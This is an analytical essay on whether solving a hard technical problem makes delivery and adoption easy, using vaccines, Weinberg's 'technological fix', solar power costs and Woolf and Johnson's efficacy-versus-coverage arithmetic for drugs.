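# Does solving the hard technical problem make the remaining problems easy?

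## What the argument claims

People who work on a difficult technical problem often say that everything after it will be comparatively easy. For example, they might say that once researchers find a vaccine, the factories, budgets and clinics will follow. They usually also advise working on the technical problem first and dealing with the rest later. A convenient name for this reasoning is the "once solved" argument. It appears in medicine, energy policy, business and, more recently, AI safety, where the technical problem is usually alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably pursue what their makers intend.

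Julien Danjou's *Tech Is the Easy Part* gives an example of the argument from business. Danjou runs a software company, Mergify, and invests in young firms. A start-up with two co-founders, one technical and one not, asked for his advice. After a couple of years of research, they had patents pending and what they considered a breakthrough, an AI system that could generate any app in a few hours, and they were ready to raise several million euros. Danjou asked what the product was, who would buy it, how they would distribute it and what advantage they had over anybody else. By his account, they had no particular market in mind, no distribution plan and not really a product. After an hour of these questions, the non-technical co-founder answered, "Well, we did the hard part. We solved the tech."

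Danjou thinks the co-founder had it backwards. He writes that the hard thing for a technical founder is almost never the technology, which the founder already knows how to solve. He may well be right about this company, but the general claim deserves less confidence. Founders whose technology failed in the laboratory don't try to raise several million euros to sell it, so an investor mostly meets founders whose technology works or seems to.

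The upstream problem is the technical problem whose solution the later steps need, such as finding a vaccine. A downstream problem is anything that must still happen once the solution exists, such as making the vaccine, paying for it, delivering it or persuading people to accept it. Technical work makes something possible, while social work gets people and institutions to agree to it, pay for it or use it. The two distinctions largely overlap, but designing a factory is downstream technical work, and persuading volunteers to join a clinical trial is upstream social work, because it happens before anyone knows whether the vaccine protects people.

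With those terms, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Necessity: nothing downstream does any good without the technical solution.
2. Comparison: the downstream problems are easier than the upstream one.
3. Easing: solving the upstream problem makes the downstream problems easier than they were before.
4. Priority: effort should therefore go to the upstream problem first, or only there.

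Hardly anyone states all four claims. Danjou's co-founder stated only the comparison ("we did the hard part") and acted as if the priority followed from it. A listener who accepts one of the claims tends to accept the others too, even though some can easily be true while others are false.

### One vaccine, told three ways

Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year in one country. It has no treatment, and only a vaccine could prevent it. Developing a vaccine is then clearly necessary, because nurses, clinics and willing parents will not save anybody from the disease until one exists.

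A vaccine can be indispensable and still be easier to develop than to deliver. Suppose thirty scientists develop one in eighteen months by adapting a vaccine against a related virus. It takes three doses, a month apart, and spoils unless it stays frozen. Most of the victims live in villages without electricity, where many parents remember an earlier campaign that made children ill. Fifteen years later, the health ministry still has not reached most of the people who need it.

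The marketing writer Seth Godin gives a plausible example of this pattern in *Solving the problem isn't the problem* (2012). Solar lanterns are safer, cheaper and healthier than kerosene lamps. Godin says they still need a distribution network that can explain these benefits to a billion people and sell them lanterns at a price that allows mass production. He gives no figures, and distribution is less separate from engineering than he suggests, since a cheaper battery would make lanterns easier to sell. Even so, developing a good lantern clearly left the distribution problem unsolved.

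In a different version of the story, the comparison holds. The search for the vaccine takes thirty years, and four candidates fail in trials. Delivery takes six years of buying refrigerators, hiring nurses and repairing roads that flood in the rainy season. Delivery is easier than the search by any reasonable measure, but the discovery did not make it easier. The refrigerators cost what they would have cost the year before, and there are just as many villages to reach. The discovery made delivery worth doing, which people readily confuse with making it easier. In computer science, a solution to one problem can sometimes be used to solve another through a translation called a reduction, but no such translation exists between finding a vaccine and delivering it.

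A discovery can even make the remaining problems harder. Some people who liked the idea of a vaccine before one existed will not like the actual vaccine, because of its price or side effects.

In the last version, the easing claim is also true. The vaccine will be a single drop on the tongue that keeps for months in the heat, and a parliament that has refused to spend money on a hypothetical vaccine will fund a real one within a week. Even so, a donor with a spare million should perhaps not give it to the search. Forty laboratories may already be looking, with as much money as they can use, while nobody is training nurses, and training enough nurses takes five years however convenient the vaccine is. If training starts only on the day of the discovery, most of the people the disease kills in the following five years, up to 500,000, will die while a working vaccine exists.

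The conclusion also requires that an additional unit of effort achieve more upstream than downstream, a premise people seldom state. A problem's difficulty doesn't establish this, because a hard problem may be desperately short of people, may already have plenty, or may be beyond anyone's help for now. This premise seems to be the weakest part of the argument, and it is weaker still when people go from saying that upstream work should come first to saying that it is the only work to do. Someone can reasonably put most of the effort upstream and still start the slow downstream jobs early.

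### Easier than the breakthrough, and still not easy

A task can be easier than another and still be very large. In the version with the thirty-year search and the six-year delivery, suppose the vaccine protects perfectly and the share of people vaccinated rises evenly from zero to 100% over the six years. Without a vaccine, the disease would have killed 600,000 people in that time, so about 300,000 people still die after the breakthrough.

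The first weeks of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States were a real but brief example. By the morning of 4 January 2021, the country had distributed 11.4 million doses of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines but given only 2.1 million of them, fewer than one in five, as Mundell (2021) reported in *'Warp speed' officials say U.S. COVID vaccine distribution too slow*. Moncef Slaoui, scientific adviser to the federal programme for speeding up the vaccines, had conceded the week before that the number was lower than officials had hoped. The campaign was then about three weeks old, and the pace later rose a great deal. The figures show that a government can have the vaccine, the money and a strong motive and still leave most of the doses unused, but they are not evidence that injecting people was harder than inventing the vaccines.

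Two quantities keep the parts of such a story separate. Efficacy is how much good a treatment or tool does for those who receive it properly. Coverage is the share of those who could benefit who actually receive it. In the simplest case, where everyone runs the same risk and one person's vaccination does not protect the neighbours, the arithmetic is

deaths prevented = deaths expected × efficacy × coverage.

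If a disease kills 100,000 people a year, a vaccine that prevents 90% of deaths among the vaccinated and reaches half the people at risk would prevent 100,000 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 45,000 deaths a year.

The Health Journalism Glossary's *Vaccine efficacy and effectiveness* applies "efficacy" to a vaccine's performance in clinical trials and "effectiveness" to its performance in everyday life. Both terms compare vaccinated people with unvaccinated people, without accounting for how many people got the vaccine, so "effectiveness", despite its name, doesn't measure the whole result.

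The formula also shows that both factors are necessary, since the product is zero if either efficacy or coverage is zero. People who say that nothing works without the technical solution have the first case in mind, but a vaccine that nobody receives also prevents no deaths. Necessity therefore cannot by itself be a reason for preferring one factor over the other. The search for a vaccine and its delivery do tend to fail differently. The search can produce nothing after thirty years, while delivery more often stalls at 50% or 60% coverage, after doing a lot of good but leaving many people unreached. Someone who calls the search harder may mean that it was more likely to produce nothing, and someone who calls delivery harder may mean that it is never quite finished, so both can be right.

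### Why the same step looks easy to one person and hard to another

Two people who agree that no technical obstacle remains may still disagree completely about how much work is left. In *Two types of software engineers*, the programmer Thorsten Ball traces this to a habit of mind. One engineer thinks "easy, people can just do X", and another thinks the same problem is very hard because it requires people to do X. For example, one engineer proposes asking colleagues not to release new software at a certain hour, and the other asks what happens when somebody does it anyway. One suggests writing down a new procedure and asking everybody to follow it, and the other asks how to make sure that anybody reads it. In Ball's last example, the first engineer wants to build a system that four parties will use and that stops them from cheating one another, while the second notices that somebody must first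 get all four parties to use it.

The optimist in these examples has the facts right, but may be wrong to assume that a problem is easy because it has no technical obstacle. Someone who says "People only have to turn up for the injection" makes the same assumption.

Ball calls this a tiny theory and is unsure where to draw the line between the two types. The observation is shrewd, but Ball plainly prefers the second engineer, and it is not a finding about engineers in general. The second engineer can also be wrong. Ball remarks that people will install a security update to get new emojis, so changing what people do is sometimes easy if somebody has thought about what they want.

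*Why Don't You Just…* (2026), an essay on the advice that comfortable people give to others, lists some of what the optimist overlooks: the things a person must already have before taking the suggested step, the time and money it requires, and the attention it takes from someone with other worries. Its main example is Universal Credit, which merged six British welfare payments into one and required claimants to apply online. Officials sometimes told people without internet access to go to the library. According to the essay, some libraries required a membership card to use a computer, and getting a card required proof of address, which many of these claimants did not have. The officials missed this because they had never needed to borrow a computer without an address. People who design a technology are usually just as unfamiliar with the circumstances of the people who are supposed to adopt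 it.

Even people who have noticed the downstream problems might keep working upstream. Danjou attributes this to feedback. Technical work is "legible" because a programmer can write code, test it and find out whether the problem is solved. Distribution offers nothing so clear, and a company can do everything right and still fail, so technical teams return to work where effort is visibly rewarded. In *The hard problem with hard problems*, David MacIver suggests that people concentrate on the hard part of a project because they expect to fail there and its difficulty gives them an excuse in advance. They then neglect ordinary tasks that could just as easily make the project fail. MacIver has seen software projects with difficult goals and wholly inadequate testing that were constantly delayed by bugs.

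These two explanations differ somewhat, since in one technical work attracts people because success is visible, and in the other because failure is forgivable. Each rests only on its writer's experience. But both imply that people may choose the upstream problem for reasons unrelated to where their effort would do the most good, which matters for the priority claim. MacIver's example of untested software also shows that the neglected easy part need not be social, since testing is technical work.

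### Three positions

Writers on the question have taken three main positions, and they do not line up neatly with the four claims.

The technology-first position is that technical solutions deserve priority because they can bypass social problems or reduce them. Alvin Weinberg gave the classic version in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), calling it the "technological fix". He started from the premise that social problems are harder than technical ones, which is nearly the opposite of what Danjou's co-founder assumed.

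The delivery-first position is that getting existing solutions to everyone who needs them often does more good than improving the solutions. Woolf and Johnson (2005) make this case for American medicine in *The Break-Even Point*. They use "fidelity", a broader term than coverage, to mean whether patients get the care they need, properly delivered and at the right time.

The remaining position is that it depends on the kind of problem, because technology can largely solve some problems but not others. Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed three rules for telling them apart in a 2008 article in *Nature*. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises the article.

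## The case for putting the technical problem first

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who had worked on the first nuclear reactors, ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a large American government research centre. By 1966 President Johnson wanted federal science to help with poverty, decaying cities and race relations, and Weinberg was thinking about what his engineers could contribute. He proposed technological fixes, which he defined as either eliminating a social problem without requiring people to change their attitudes, or altering the problem enough to make it easier to solve. Those are very different achievements, and he gave examples of both.

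### One device instead of millions of decisions

Weinberg wrote that a social problem exists because many people individually behave in a socially unacceptable way. Solving it means persuading all of them to behave differently, usually by giving up something they want now for a later benefit. A technical problem involves far fewer decisions. Once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, organising the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, was simple by comparison. In a lecture earlier the same year, *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), Weinberg said that every scientist on the project also had to decide whether to work on a bomb, but only once rather than before each new experiment.

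Weinberg's best illustration was birth control. A woman who takes the pill has to stay motivated every day, while a woman who has an intra-uterine device (IUD) fitted only has to decide once. He thought the IUD was probably the most important new fix of his time, although he admitted that it dealt with only part of the problem in places where a man's standing depended on how many children he had. He also borrowed an example from the car safety campaigner Ralph Nader, that building safer cars is quicker and probably surer than teaching everybody to drive carefully.

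*The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (Johnston, 2018) gives an earlier example of this reasoning from Howard Scott, the leader of an American movement that wanted engineers to run society. In a 1921 newspaper interview, Scott described streetcar passengers who kept falling off crowded outside platforms. Laws, policing and public education had not stopped the falls, so the engineers built cars without platforms. The example is hard to fault, because only the streetcar companies had to agree to the change and it made these falls impossible.

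Weinberg also thought that engineers can judge success more easily than reformers can. A hydrogen bomb either explodes or doesn't, but nobody can say exactly when a city has been renewed. Engineers can still fail, though, even when the test of success is clear. In the same lecture he mentioned the nuclear-powered aeroplane, on which the government had spent about a billion dollars before concluding that it was too difficult. He also had "little doubt" that within ten to twenty years huge nuclear plants would be turning seawater into fresh water on many dry coasts, but such plants never became common.

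In 1967 Weinberg went further and wrote that a technological invention is easier to "make and put into use" than a social one. *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) quotes this as the opening of a paper for the National Academy of Sciences. Weinberg's reasons mostly support the claim that technological inventions are easier to make, and one of his examples counts against the claim that they are easier to put into use. To show how hard it is to change people's habits, he cited reports that some rice eaters in India would rather starve than eat the wheat America sent them. The reports may well have been exaggerated, but if they were true, the Americans had already grown and shipped the wheat, and the remaining difficulty was getting people to use a physical product.

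### What a fix leaves in place

Weinberg conceded more to his critics than people who use his phrase today tend to remember. His main example from the past was poverty, which he thought mass production had made manageable without a socialist revolution, though he noted in the lecture that this had taken a hundred years. His other example was war, which the hydrogen bomb had discouraged by making a large one suicidal, without making anybody more peaceable. He called the resulting peace "metastable", a physicist's word for a state that survives small disturbances but not large ones. An attacker who struck first still had a great advantage, and the gap between rich and poor nations remained.

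More generally, he wrote, fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another. He agreed that putting a fix into effect takes social action, and that technology "will never replace social engineering", by which he meant law, education and persuasion. But he still claimed that a fix gives reformers more options and more time.

Buying time helps only if somebody uses it. Johnston found letters in which Weinberg suggested air-conditioning the slums, because riots seemed to come in the hottest weather. Weinberg wrote to the president's science adviser in August 1965, two days after the end of the riots in Watts, a black neighbourhood of Los Angeles. He estimated the cost at $40 million for some 150,000 homes, and hoped to prevent riots for long enough to give "more profound social changes" a chance. He admitted to another correspondent that the idea was superficial and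 possibly heartless, but thought it might work. Perhaps it would have, but a government that no longer fears riots also has less reason to make the profound changes, and Weinberg's letters give no reason why it would make them anyway.

The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess made a broader objection of this kind at a conference in Bucharest in 1972. According to *Deep Ecology in Bucharest* (Anker, 2008), which introduces and translates the lecture, several speakers there expected better technology and management to solve environmental problems. Naess called their movement "shallow" because it fought pollution and resource depletion in isolation from ways of life, economic systems and power. As Johnston summarises it, Naess thought that fixes favour the status quo because the people who propose them take the present way of life for granted and define the problem to suit it.

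This objection is partly about who pays. Naess (1973) pointed out in *The Shallow and the Deep, Long Range Ecology Movements* that anti-pollution devices widen class differences if they raise the price of necessities. In Bucharest, he also warned that standards West Germany or the United States could afford would make poor countries' industries less competitive. This is a good objection to expensive fixes, but it has much less force against a fix that makes necessities cheaper.

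The rest of the objection is about what the problem is. Discussing water shortages, Weinberg asked what right anyone had to deny Americans their green lawns, clean cars and swimming pools if engineers could supply more water. He saw it as a merit of desalination that people could keep their lawns. Someone who thinks the lawns are the problem will see that as a defect, and no engineering result can settle the disagreement. Naess, who was not against technology as such, wrote that responsible environmental policy required "an exponential growth of technical skill and invention", but in directions that governments were not then supporting.

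Weinberg also favored putting technical work first because the government already had large laboratories full of physicists and engineers, and nothing comparable for social problems. He asked it to use what it had. His argument depends on where additional effort would achieve most, a premise that usually goes unstated. It was also convenient for a laboratory director, and Weinberg soon proposed turning places like Oak Ridge into institutes for national social problems. That doesn't make it wrong. Reactor engineers cannot easily become social reformers, and if they would otherwise do nothing about smog, even a partial fix from them is a gain.

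### When the clean option is also the cheap one

The April lecture is most persuasive on smog. Weinberg thought a fix works with human nature as it is, "with all its cupidity and crassness and indolence". Drivers will resist paying for an expensive gadget that cleans their exhaust. If engineers can offer them an electric car that is cheaper to run and doesn't pollute, they will buy it to save money.

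A little algebra shows how this works and where it stops. Let *c* be the extra cost of the clean option, *D* the harm to the whole world that it prevents, and *s* the share of that harm which would have fallen on the buyer. The world as a whole gains from the switch when

*c* < *D*,

but the buyer gains only when

*c* < *sD*.

When *c* lies between *sD* and *D*, the switch is worth making overall, but nobody wants to make it themselves. Treaties, taxes and appeals to conscience are meant to address this problem.

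Suppose a country needs a new power station. Clean power costs $30 more per megawatt-hour than coal and prevents $60 of damage, of which 2%, or $1.20, would have fallen on that country. The world would gain $30 from the clean station, but the country would lose $28.80, so it builds the coal station unless others tax, pay or shame it into choosing clean power. If engineers cut the extra cost to $10, the country still prefers coal, but a tax of $9 is enough to change its decision, compared with $29 before. If they make clean power $5 cheaper than coal, the country builds the clean station without a tax or treaty, even if it doesn't care about the climate.

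After American climate legislation and attempts to negotiate a binding treaty had both failed, some people concluded that the world should stop negotiating over emissions and concentrate on making clean energy cheap. Michael Levi described their reasoning in *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2013). In the treaty negotiations, each country had tried to leave as much of the cost as possible to the others. They reasoned that if clean technology became cheaper than fossil fuel, every country would want it and there would be no burden left to share.

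Levi thought much of this sounded persuasive but saw good reason to believe it was wrong. Somebody has to pay for making the technology cheap, and a government can promote it only through taxes, spending or regulation, which voters and parties were already fighting about. There was considerable uproar when the solar company Solyndra defaulted on a $535 million federal loan. Clean energy also creates losers, because cutting emissions means burning less coal and oil as well as building more solar panels. Countries may also quarrel over who gets to sell the panels, even if they no longer disagree about who must cut emissions.

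His best objection is about power stations that already exist. In the example above, say that clean power costs $60 per megawatt-hour and power from a new coal station costs $65, of which $35 pays for building the station and $30 for running it. A country that has no station chooses clean power and saves $5. A country that built its coal station last year has already spent the construction money, so it compares $60 with $30 and keeps burning coal. Going clean would cost that country an extra $30, as it did before the engineers began, so a tax or a treaty is needed again.

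Levi still wanted governments to support research and the first full-scale plants, and to treat cheaper technology as a way to make later regulation less painful and so easier to pass. This is the case in which the tax falls from $29 to $9, and it matches the more modest half of Weinberg's definition.

### Solar power since it became cheap

When Levi wrote, all this was mostly speculation. Clean power has since become cheap in much of the world. The installed cost of solar power has fallen by 87% since 2010, according to International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) figures reported in pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026). The batteries needed to supply solar power at night have become cheaper even faster. Dardour and Zamora (2026), writing for IRENA, put the cost of a large battery that can run for four hours at about $140 per kilowatt-hour of storage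 in 2025, nearly 30% less than a year earlier and about 95% less than in 2010. At sunny sites, round-the-clock power from solar panels and storage now costs $54 to $82 per megawatt-hour, compared with $70 to $85 for power from new coal stations in China and more than $100 for power from new gas stations worldwide. Solar power with storage is therefore cheaper than new coal at the best sites and costs about the same at the more expensive ones.

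Buyers have responded much as Weinberg would have predicted. The world added 605 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, three-quarters of all new renewable capacity, according to International Energy Agency figures reported in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). A gigawatt is about the output of one large nuclear reactor, although solar panels reach their full output only in strong sun. Solar supplied just over 8% of the world's electricity that year, and its output was more than twice that of 2022.

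Many of the governments behind this growth are also acting in their own interest. After the war on Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, renewable energy rose "to the top of the policy agenda in many countries", according to an IEA passage quoted in Beer (2026), *IEA Sees Renewables Surging World-Wide as Countries Seek Energy Security, Lower Costs*. A country that builds solar panels to avoid depending on fuel shipped by tanker doesn't need a climate treaty to persuade it. This is good evidence for the easing claim.

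But politics is still necessary. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the IEA expects another 3,600 gigawatts of solar power between 2026 and 2031, and that it attributes solar's appeal to low costs combined with "robust policy support". Because both are present, it is difficult to say how much low costs would have achieved alone.

China offers a rough test, because its policy changed while panels stayed cheap. SolarPower Europe, an industry association, forecast that Chinese installations would fall by 24% in 2026 after the change. In a report covered by pv Europe, it expected this to reduce the world total by 8%, from 664 to 612 gigawatts (it counts more capacity than the agency does), even though installations would grow in every other region. Part of the fall is probably due to developers rushing to finish projects in early 2025, before the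 new rules arrived. But even after an 87% fall in costs, government policy still affects how much solar China, the largest market, installs.

In a growing number of countries, the obstacles to solar power are now permits, grid connections and congested power lines rather than the price of panels, as pv magazine's *Solar approaches 3 TW, but the industry faces new challenges* (2026) explains. The United States installed less solar power in 2025 than in 2024, and IEA PVPS's *A Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2025* (2026) names grid connections and uncertain policy as causes. In Europe, 40% of grids are more than forty years old, according to an S&P Global report described by Saur Energy.

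Some of these difficulties come from solar power's success. When many panels produce power at the same time, grid operators have to switch some of them off, and electricity prices can fall below zero, so producers pay to get rid of their power. This fits Weinberg's warning that fixes replace one problem with another well, except that the new problem is partly technical too. Batteries can move midday power to the evening, and about a quarter of the large-scale solar capacity built in 2025 came with storage.

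Financing is another obstacle. Almost the whole cost of a solar plant must be paid before it sells any electricity, so the interest rate strongly affects the cost of that electricity. According to IRENA's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025), the cost of installing solar plants fell by more than 10% in 2024, but the cost of the electricity they produce over their lifetime rose by 0.6%, partly because of financing costs. Interest rates tend to be highest in poor countries, many of which have excellent sunshine. De l'Epine (2026) thinks the world cannot install a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of solar power a year until markets in Africa and Latin America develop.

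The figures also partly support Levi's worry about existing fossil-fuel plants. TaiyangNews' *IEA: Solar PV Leads Global Energy Supply Growth For 1st Time* reports that solar power met more than a quarter of the growth in the world's energy demand in 2025, a larger share than any other source, but that natural gas met another 17%. Clean technologies installed since 2019 already displace as much fossil fuel as all the energy Latin America uses in a year, so they do reduce emissions. But a country can meet new demand with solar panels and keep running its existing fossil-fuel plants. *IRENA: Global renewable capacity additions must double* (Casey, 2026) reports IRENA's estimate that yearly additions of renewable capacity would have to almost double, to 1,200 gigawatts, to meet the targets governments agreed at the COP28 climate conference.

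Solar power also complicates the case for doing the technical work first, because a good part of its technical success came from downstream work that began while the product was still too expensive. IRENA's *91% of New Renewable Projects Now Cheaper Than Fossil Fuels Alternatives* attributes the fall in battery costs to larger-scale manufacturing and better production methods as well as to better materials. Manufacturers build large factories when they expect many customers, and in the early years of solar power many customers bought panels only because governments subsidised them.

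Solar power also suits Weinberg's argument unusually well, because whoever buys a panel gets electricity as well as cleaner air. By contrast, a device that captures carbon dioxide from a power station's chimney only adds to the cost of building and running the station, unless somebody wants to buy the gas. Engineers can reduce that extra cost but not eliminate it, so hardly any owner will install the device without a law or a payment. A better device makes the law cheaper to obey and probably easier to pass, but the campaign for the law still has to succeed. Weinberg was right that some technical solutions shrink the social problem, occasionally to almost nothing, but that is no reason to assume that the next one will. People who want to postpone the social work should first find out whether their technology would be worth buying without a law or a payment.

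## The case for putting delivery first

By the summer of 1969 the United States could send men to the Moon but had not eliminated the slums in its cities. Shortly before Apollo 11 took off, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy went to see Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, with as many as 150 people from poor black families. Abernathy told him that the money for Apollo would do more good feeding people on Earth. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon*, Paine replied that poverty made Apollo "look like child's play", and that he would call off the launch if that could solve poverty.

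The economist Richard Nelson wrote a book about this contrast, *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977). He accepted that it arises partly because firms and governments spend far more on some problems than on others, but he also thought that people are much better at learning how to do some things than others. *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (2011) contrasts the great advances against disease with the little progress schools had made in educating children. In *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (2002), Nelson explained such differences largely by how much people can learn from experiments. A ship's doctor can give sailors lime juice and see whether it prevents scurvy, and any other doctor can then do the same. When a teaching method works in one school, nobody can say exactly what the teachers did, and the method often fails in the next school.

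Delivery fell short even in medicine, one of Nelson's success stories. Woolf and Johnson, a family doctor and a biostatistician in Virginia, cited an estimate that Americans received only 55% of the health care that experts recommended for them. Doctors already knew how to help these patients, often with a cheap pill.

### The break-even point

Woolf and Johnson asked how much better a new drug must be to do as much good as giving the old one to everybody who needs it. With *D* expected deaths, efficacy *E* and present coverage *C*, the old drug would prevent *D* × *E* deaths if every eligible patient received it. A new drug with efficacy *N* that reaches the same share of patients as the old one prevents *D* × *N* × *C*. The two strategies do equal good when

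*D* × *N* × *C* = *D* × *E*,

which means

*N* = *E* ÷ *C*.

The break-even efficacy is how effective a new drug must be to save as many lives as giving the existing drug to everyone who needs it. Suppose a disease would kill 100,000 people a year if untreated, and a drug prevents 20% of deaths among those who take it. If 80% of patients get the drug, it saves 16,000 lives, and giving it to the rest would save 4,000 more. A new drug that still reached only 80% would need an efficacy of 25% to save as many. If the old and new drugs each reached only 60% of patients, the new one would need an efficacy of 33.3%.

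The required improvement over the old drug is 1 ÷ *C* − 1, so it depends only on coverage, *C*. If a treatment reaches half the people who need it, its replacement has to be twice as good, however good the original was. This is impossible for a vaccine that prevents 90% of deaths but reaches half the population, because its replacement would have to prevent 180% of them.

Woolf and Johnson applied the formula to two real treatments. Aspirin reduces non-fatal strokes by 23% among people who have already had a stroke or a brief warning attack, but only 58% of eligible patients were getting aspirin or a similar drug against clots. Out of 100,000 strokes otherwise expected, aspirin prevents 13,340 at that coverage and would prevent 23,000 if every eligible patient took it. To prevent as many at 58% coverage, a new drug would need an efficacy of about 40%, which Woolf and Johnson describe as a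 74% improvement on aspirin (72% before rounding). In trials that enrolled nearly 23,000 people, two newer drugs, clopidogrel and ticlopidine, were 10% to 12% better than aspirin at preventing strokes, heart attacks and similar events.

The case for delivery doesn't depend on full coverage, which hardly any treatment achieves, as Woolf and Johnson admit. A drug that is 12% better than aspirin does as much good as a 12% rise in aspirin's coverage, from 58% to 65%. American doctors could have matched the new drugs by giving aspirin to seven more patients in every hundred.

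The gap was wider for statins, the drugs that lower cholesterol. The older ones, simvastatin and pravastatin, cut deaths from coronary artery disease over five years by as much as 24%, but doctors prescribed statins to only 33% of eligible patients. At that rate of prescribing, a new statin would have to cut deaths by about 72%, three times as much, to match the benefit of giving the older ones to every eligible patient. Rosuvastatin, one of the newer drugs, lowered harmful cholesterol 26% more than pravastatin did.

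Woolf and Johnson also had evidence that doctors could do better. One trial took place at a practice where a third of the patients with coronary disease were taking cholesterol-lowering drugs. Researchers put a red notice on the front of some patients' charts that cited the guidelines and listed the changes needed to follow them. Doctors started or increased drug treatment for 94% of the patients with a notice and 10% of those without one. If reminders raised coverage from 33% to 94% everywhere, the old statins would save another 14,640 lives for every 100,000 expected deaths. By Woolf and Johnson's estimate, rosuvastatin at the existing coverage would save about 2,000.

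These figures are rough. Nobody had yet measured how many deaths rosuvastatin prevents, so Woolf and Johnson assumed that 26% more cholesterol reduction meant 26% more lives saved. They also treated the 94% as coverage, although some patients who are prescribed a statin don't take it. In an editorial in the same issue, *Misaligned Incentives in America's Health*, Teutsch and Berger (2005) pointed out that half of new patients with chronic conditions stop taking their regular medicines within a year. If half of all statin patients did so, the reminders would save about 7,300 lives instead of 14,640. The new drug's gain would also fall by half, to about 1,000, so the reminders would still save seven times as many lives.

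### What an extra life saved costs

Efficacy and coverage have the same effect in the formula: a 1% proportional rise in either, for example from 50% to 50.5%, prevents 1% more deaths. Woolf and Johnson compared perfect delivery of an old drug with a modest improvement in the drug itself, but they could equally have compared a perfect drug with a modest improvement in delivery. A drug that prevented every stroke among the 58% of patients it reached would prevent 58,000 out of 100,000, compared with 23,000 for aspirin given to everybody. Perfect drugs are about as rare as perfect delivery. The arithmetic therefore doesn't show that delivery deserves more money, only that the cheaper of the two improvements is the better buy.

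When the existing treatment is poor enough, research is probably a better use of money than delivery. Before penicillin, doctors treated syphilis with arsenic compounds, which were toxic and required a long course of injections. Getting them to every patient would have been a poor substitute for finding penicillin. The old statins also came out of laboratories, and they replaced drugs that were less effective and harder to tolerate, so their discovery probably raised coverage as well as efficacy. Woolf and Johnson concede that they present "a false dichotomy", and mention that drug companies' advertising also brings in patients who didn't know they needed treatment.

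Woolf and Johnson make a rough cost comparison. Developing a new drug cost about $800 million, or $28 for each of the 28.4 million Americans who should have been taking statins. They suggest spending that money on reminder systems. But $28 per person pays for reminders once, while roughly 19 million additional patients would need pills and check-ups every year. Each clinic also has to set up and maintain its own reminder system, whereas doctors all over the world can prescribe a new drug for decades.

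The $800 million development cost also understates what society pays for a new drug. By Woolf and Johnson's figures, clopidogrel and rosuvastatin each brought in $2 billion to $3 billion a year, so patients and insurers spent more than $800 million on each within about five months. A fair comparison would weigh those sales against the cost of the additional pills and appointments. Woolf and Johnson didn't make that comparison, and without it nobody can say how large the advantage of delivery was or be certain there was one.

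In Virginia Commonwealth University's *More U.S. lives could be saved by ensuring access*, a press release about the article, Woolf said that for every dollar Congress gave the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to develop treatments, it spent one penny on ensuring that Americans received them. The penny represents the budget of a federal agency that studies the quality of health care, about $300 million compared with $29 billion for NIH. It excludes government spending on care itself, such as Medicare, which is far larger than the agency's budget. Still, the gap between the two research budgets is striking. Even someone who strongly believes in new drugs might doubt that the hundredth dollar for NIH does more good than a second dollar for research on delivery.

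Teutsch and Berger agreed that a better balance would improve Americans' health, but they warned against assuming that closing the treatment gap would be easier or cheaper than developing new technologies. They thought history suggested the opposite. Drug companies already ran reminder and education programmes and gave some drugs away, they wrote, with only modest results. Many of the intensive programmes were expensive, and their effects faded. Both worked for Merck and held its stock, which is a reason for caution. But Merck also sold simvastatin, one of the two old statins in Woolf and Johnson's example, so it would have profited from better delivery too.

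Woolf and Johnson had cited reviews that found much larger effects. In those reviews, visits from educators to doctors raised the chance that a patient got the right care by as much as 68%, feedback on doctors' performance by as much as 250%, and reminders by as much as 420%. These increases are relative to the starting level, and coverage cannot pass 100%, so it can rise by 420% only if it starts below 20%. Aspirin use, at 58%, could have risen by 72% at most. The largest increases must therefore have come from places where few patients were getting the right care at first, and we can learn little from them about persuading the last third of patients.

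Nelson's account of schools suggests another reason for the difference. A red notice on a chart is easy to copy, but its effect depends on the doctors who read it, how much time they have and how many other notices are on the chart. A programme that works well in one clinic may therefore work less well in the next, as happens with teaching methods. Nelson also argued that spending heavily on better practice is a poor investment when people don't understand the practice well. If that is true of delivery, the first thing to fund may be research into why patients don't get their drugs, which is roughly what Woolf's penny paid for.

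The calculation also assumes that patients who miss out face the same risk as those who get treatment. Doctors may try hardest to treat the sickest patients. Suppose the 60% of patients who take a drug would have suffered 75% of the deaths without it. Extending a drug with 20% efficacy to everybody else then saves 5,000 lives instead of 8,000, and the break-even efficacy falls from 33.3% to 26.7%. But if the people who miss out are poorer and sicker, extending delivery to them saves more lives than the calculation implies.

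Woolf and Johnson's argument assumes that someone controls the money for both drugs and delivery, but nobody in American health care does, and they considered this the most important limitation. AstraZeneca developed rosuvastatin largely to compete with Pfizer, and its shareholders would not have let it spend the money on helping doctors prescribe other companies' statins. Governments and foundations have more freedom, and their choices matter most in countries where patients can't pay.

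### Six million children

About 10.8 million children under five died in 2000, nearly all in poor countries or in poor parts of middle-income ones. Jones, Steketee and colleagues (2003) estimated how many such deaths the world could prevent with what it already had. They studied the 42 countries that accounted for 90% of the deaths, or 9.7 million, and chose 23 interventions, such as breastfeeding, measles vaccine and antibiotics for pneumonia, that prevent or treat the main causes. They left out anything a poor country could not realistically offer to nearly everybody, such as emergency care in childbirth.

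For each country, Jones and colleagues used each measure's efficacy to calculate how many deaths it would prevent if its coverage rose from the current level to 99% (90% for exclusive breastfeeding in the first six months). Some measures prevent the same deaths, since a child protected from malaria by a bed net doesn't need malaria drugs. They therefore applied each measure only to the deaths that remained after the earlier ones. For example, if two measures each prevent half the deaths from a disease, together they prevent three-quarters of them (1 − 0.5 × 0.5).

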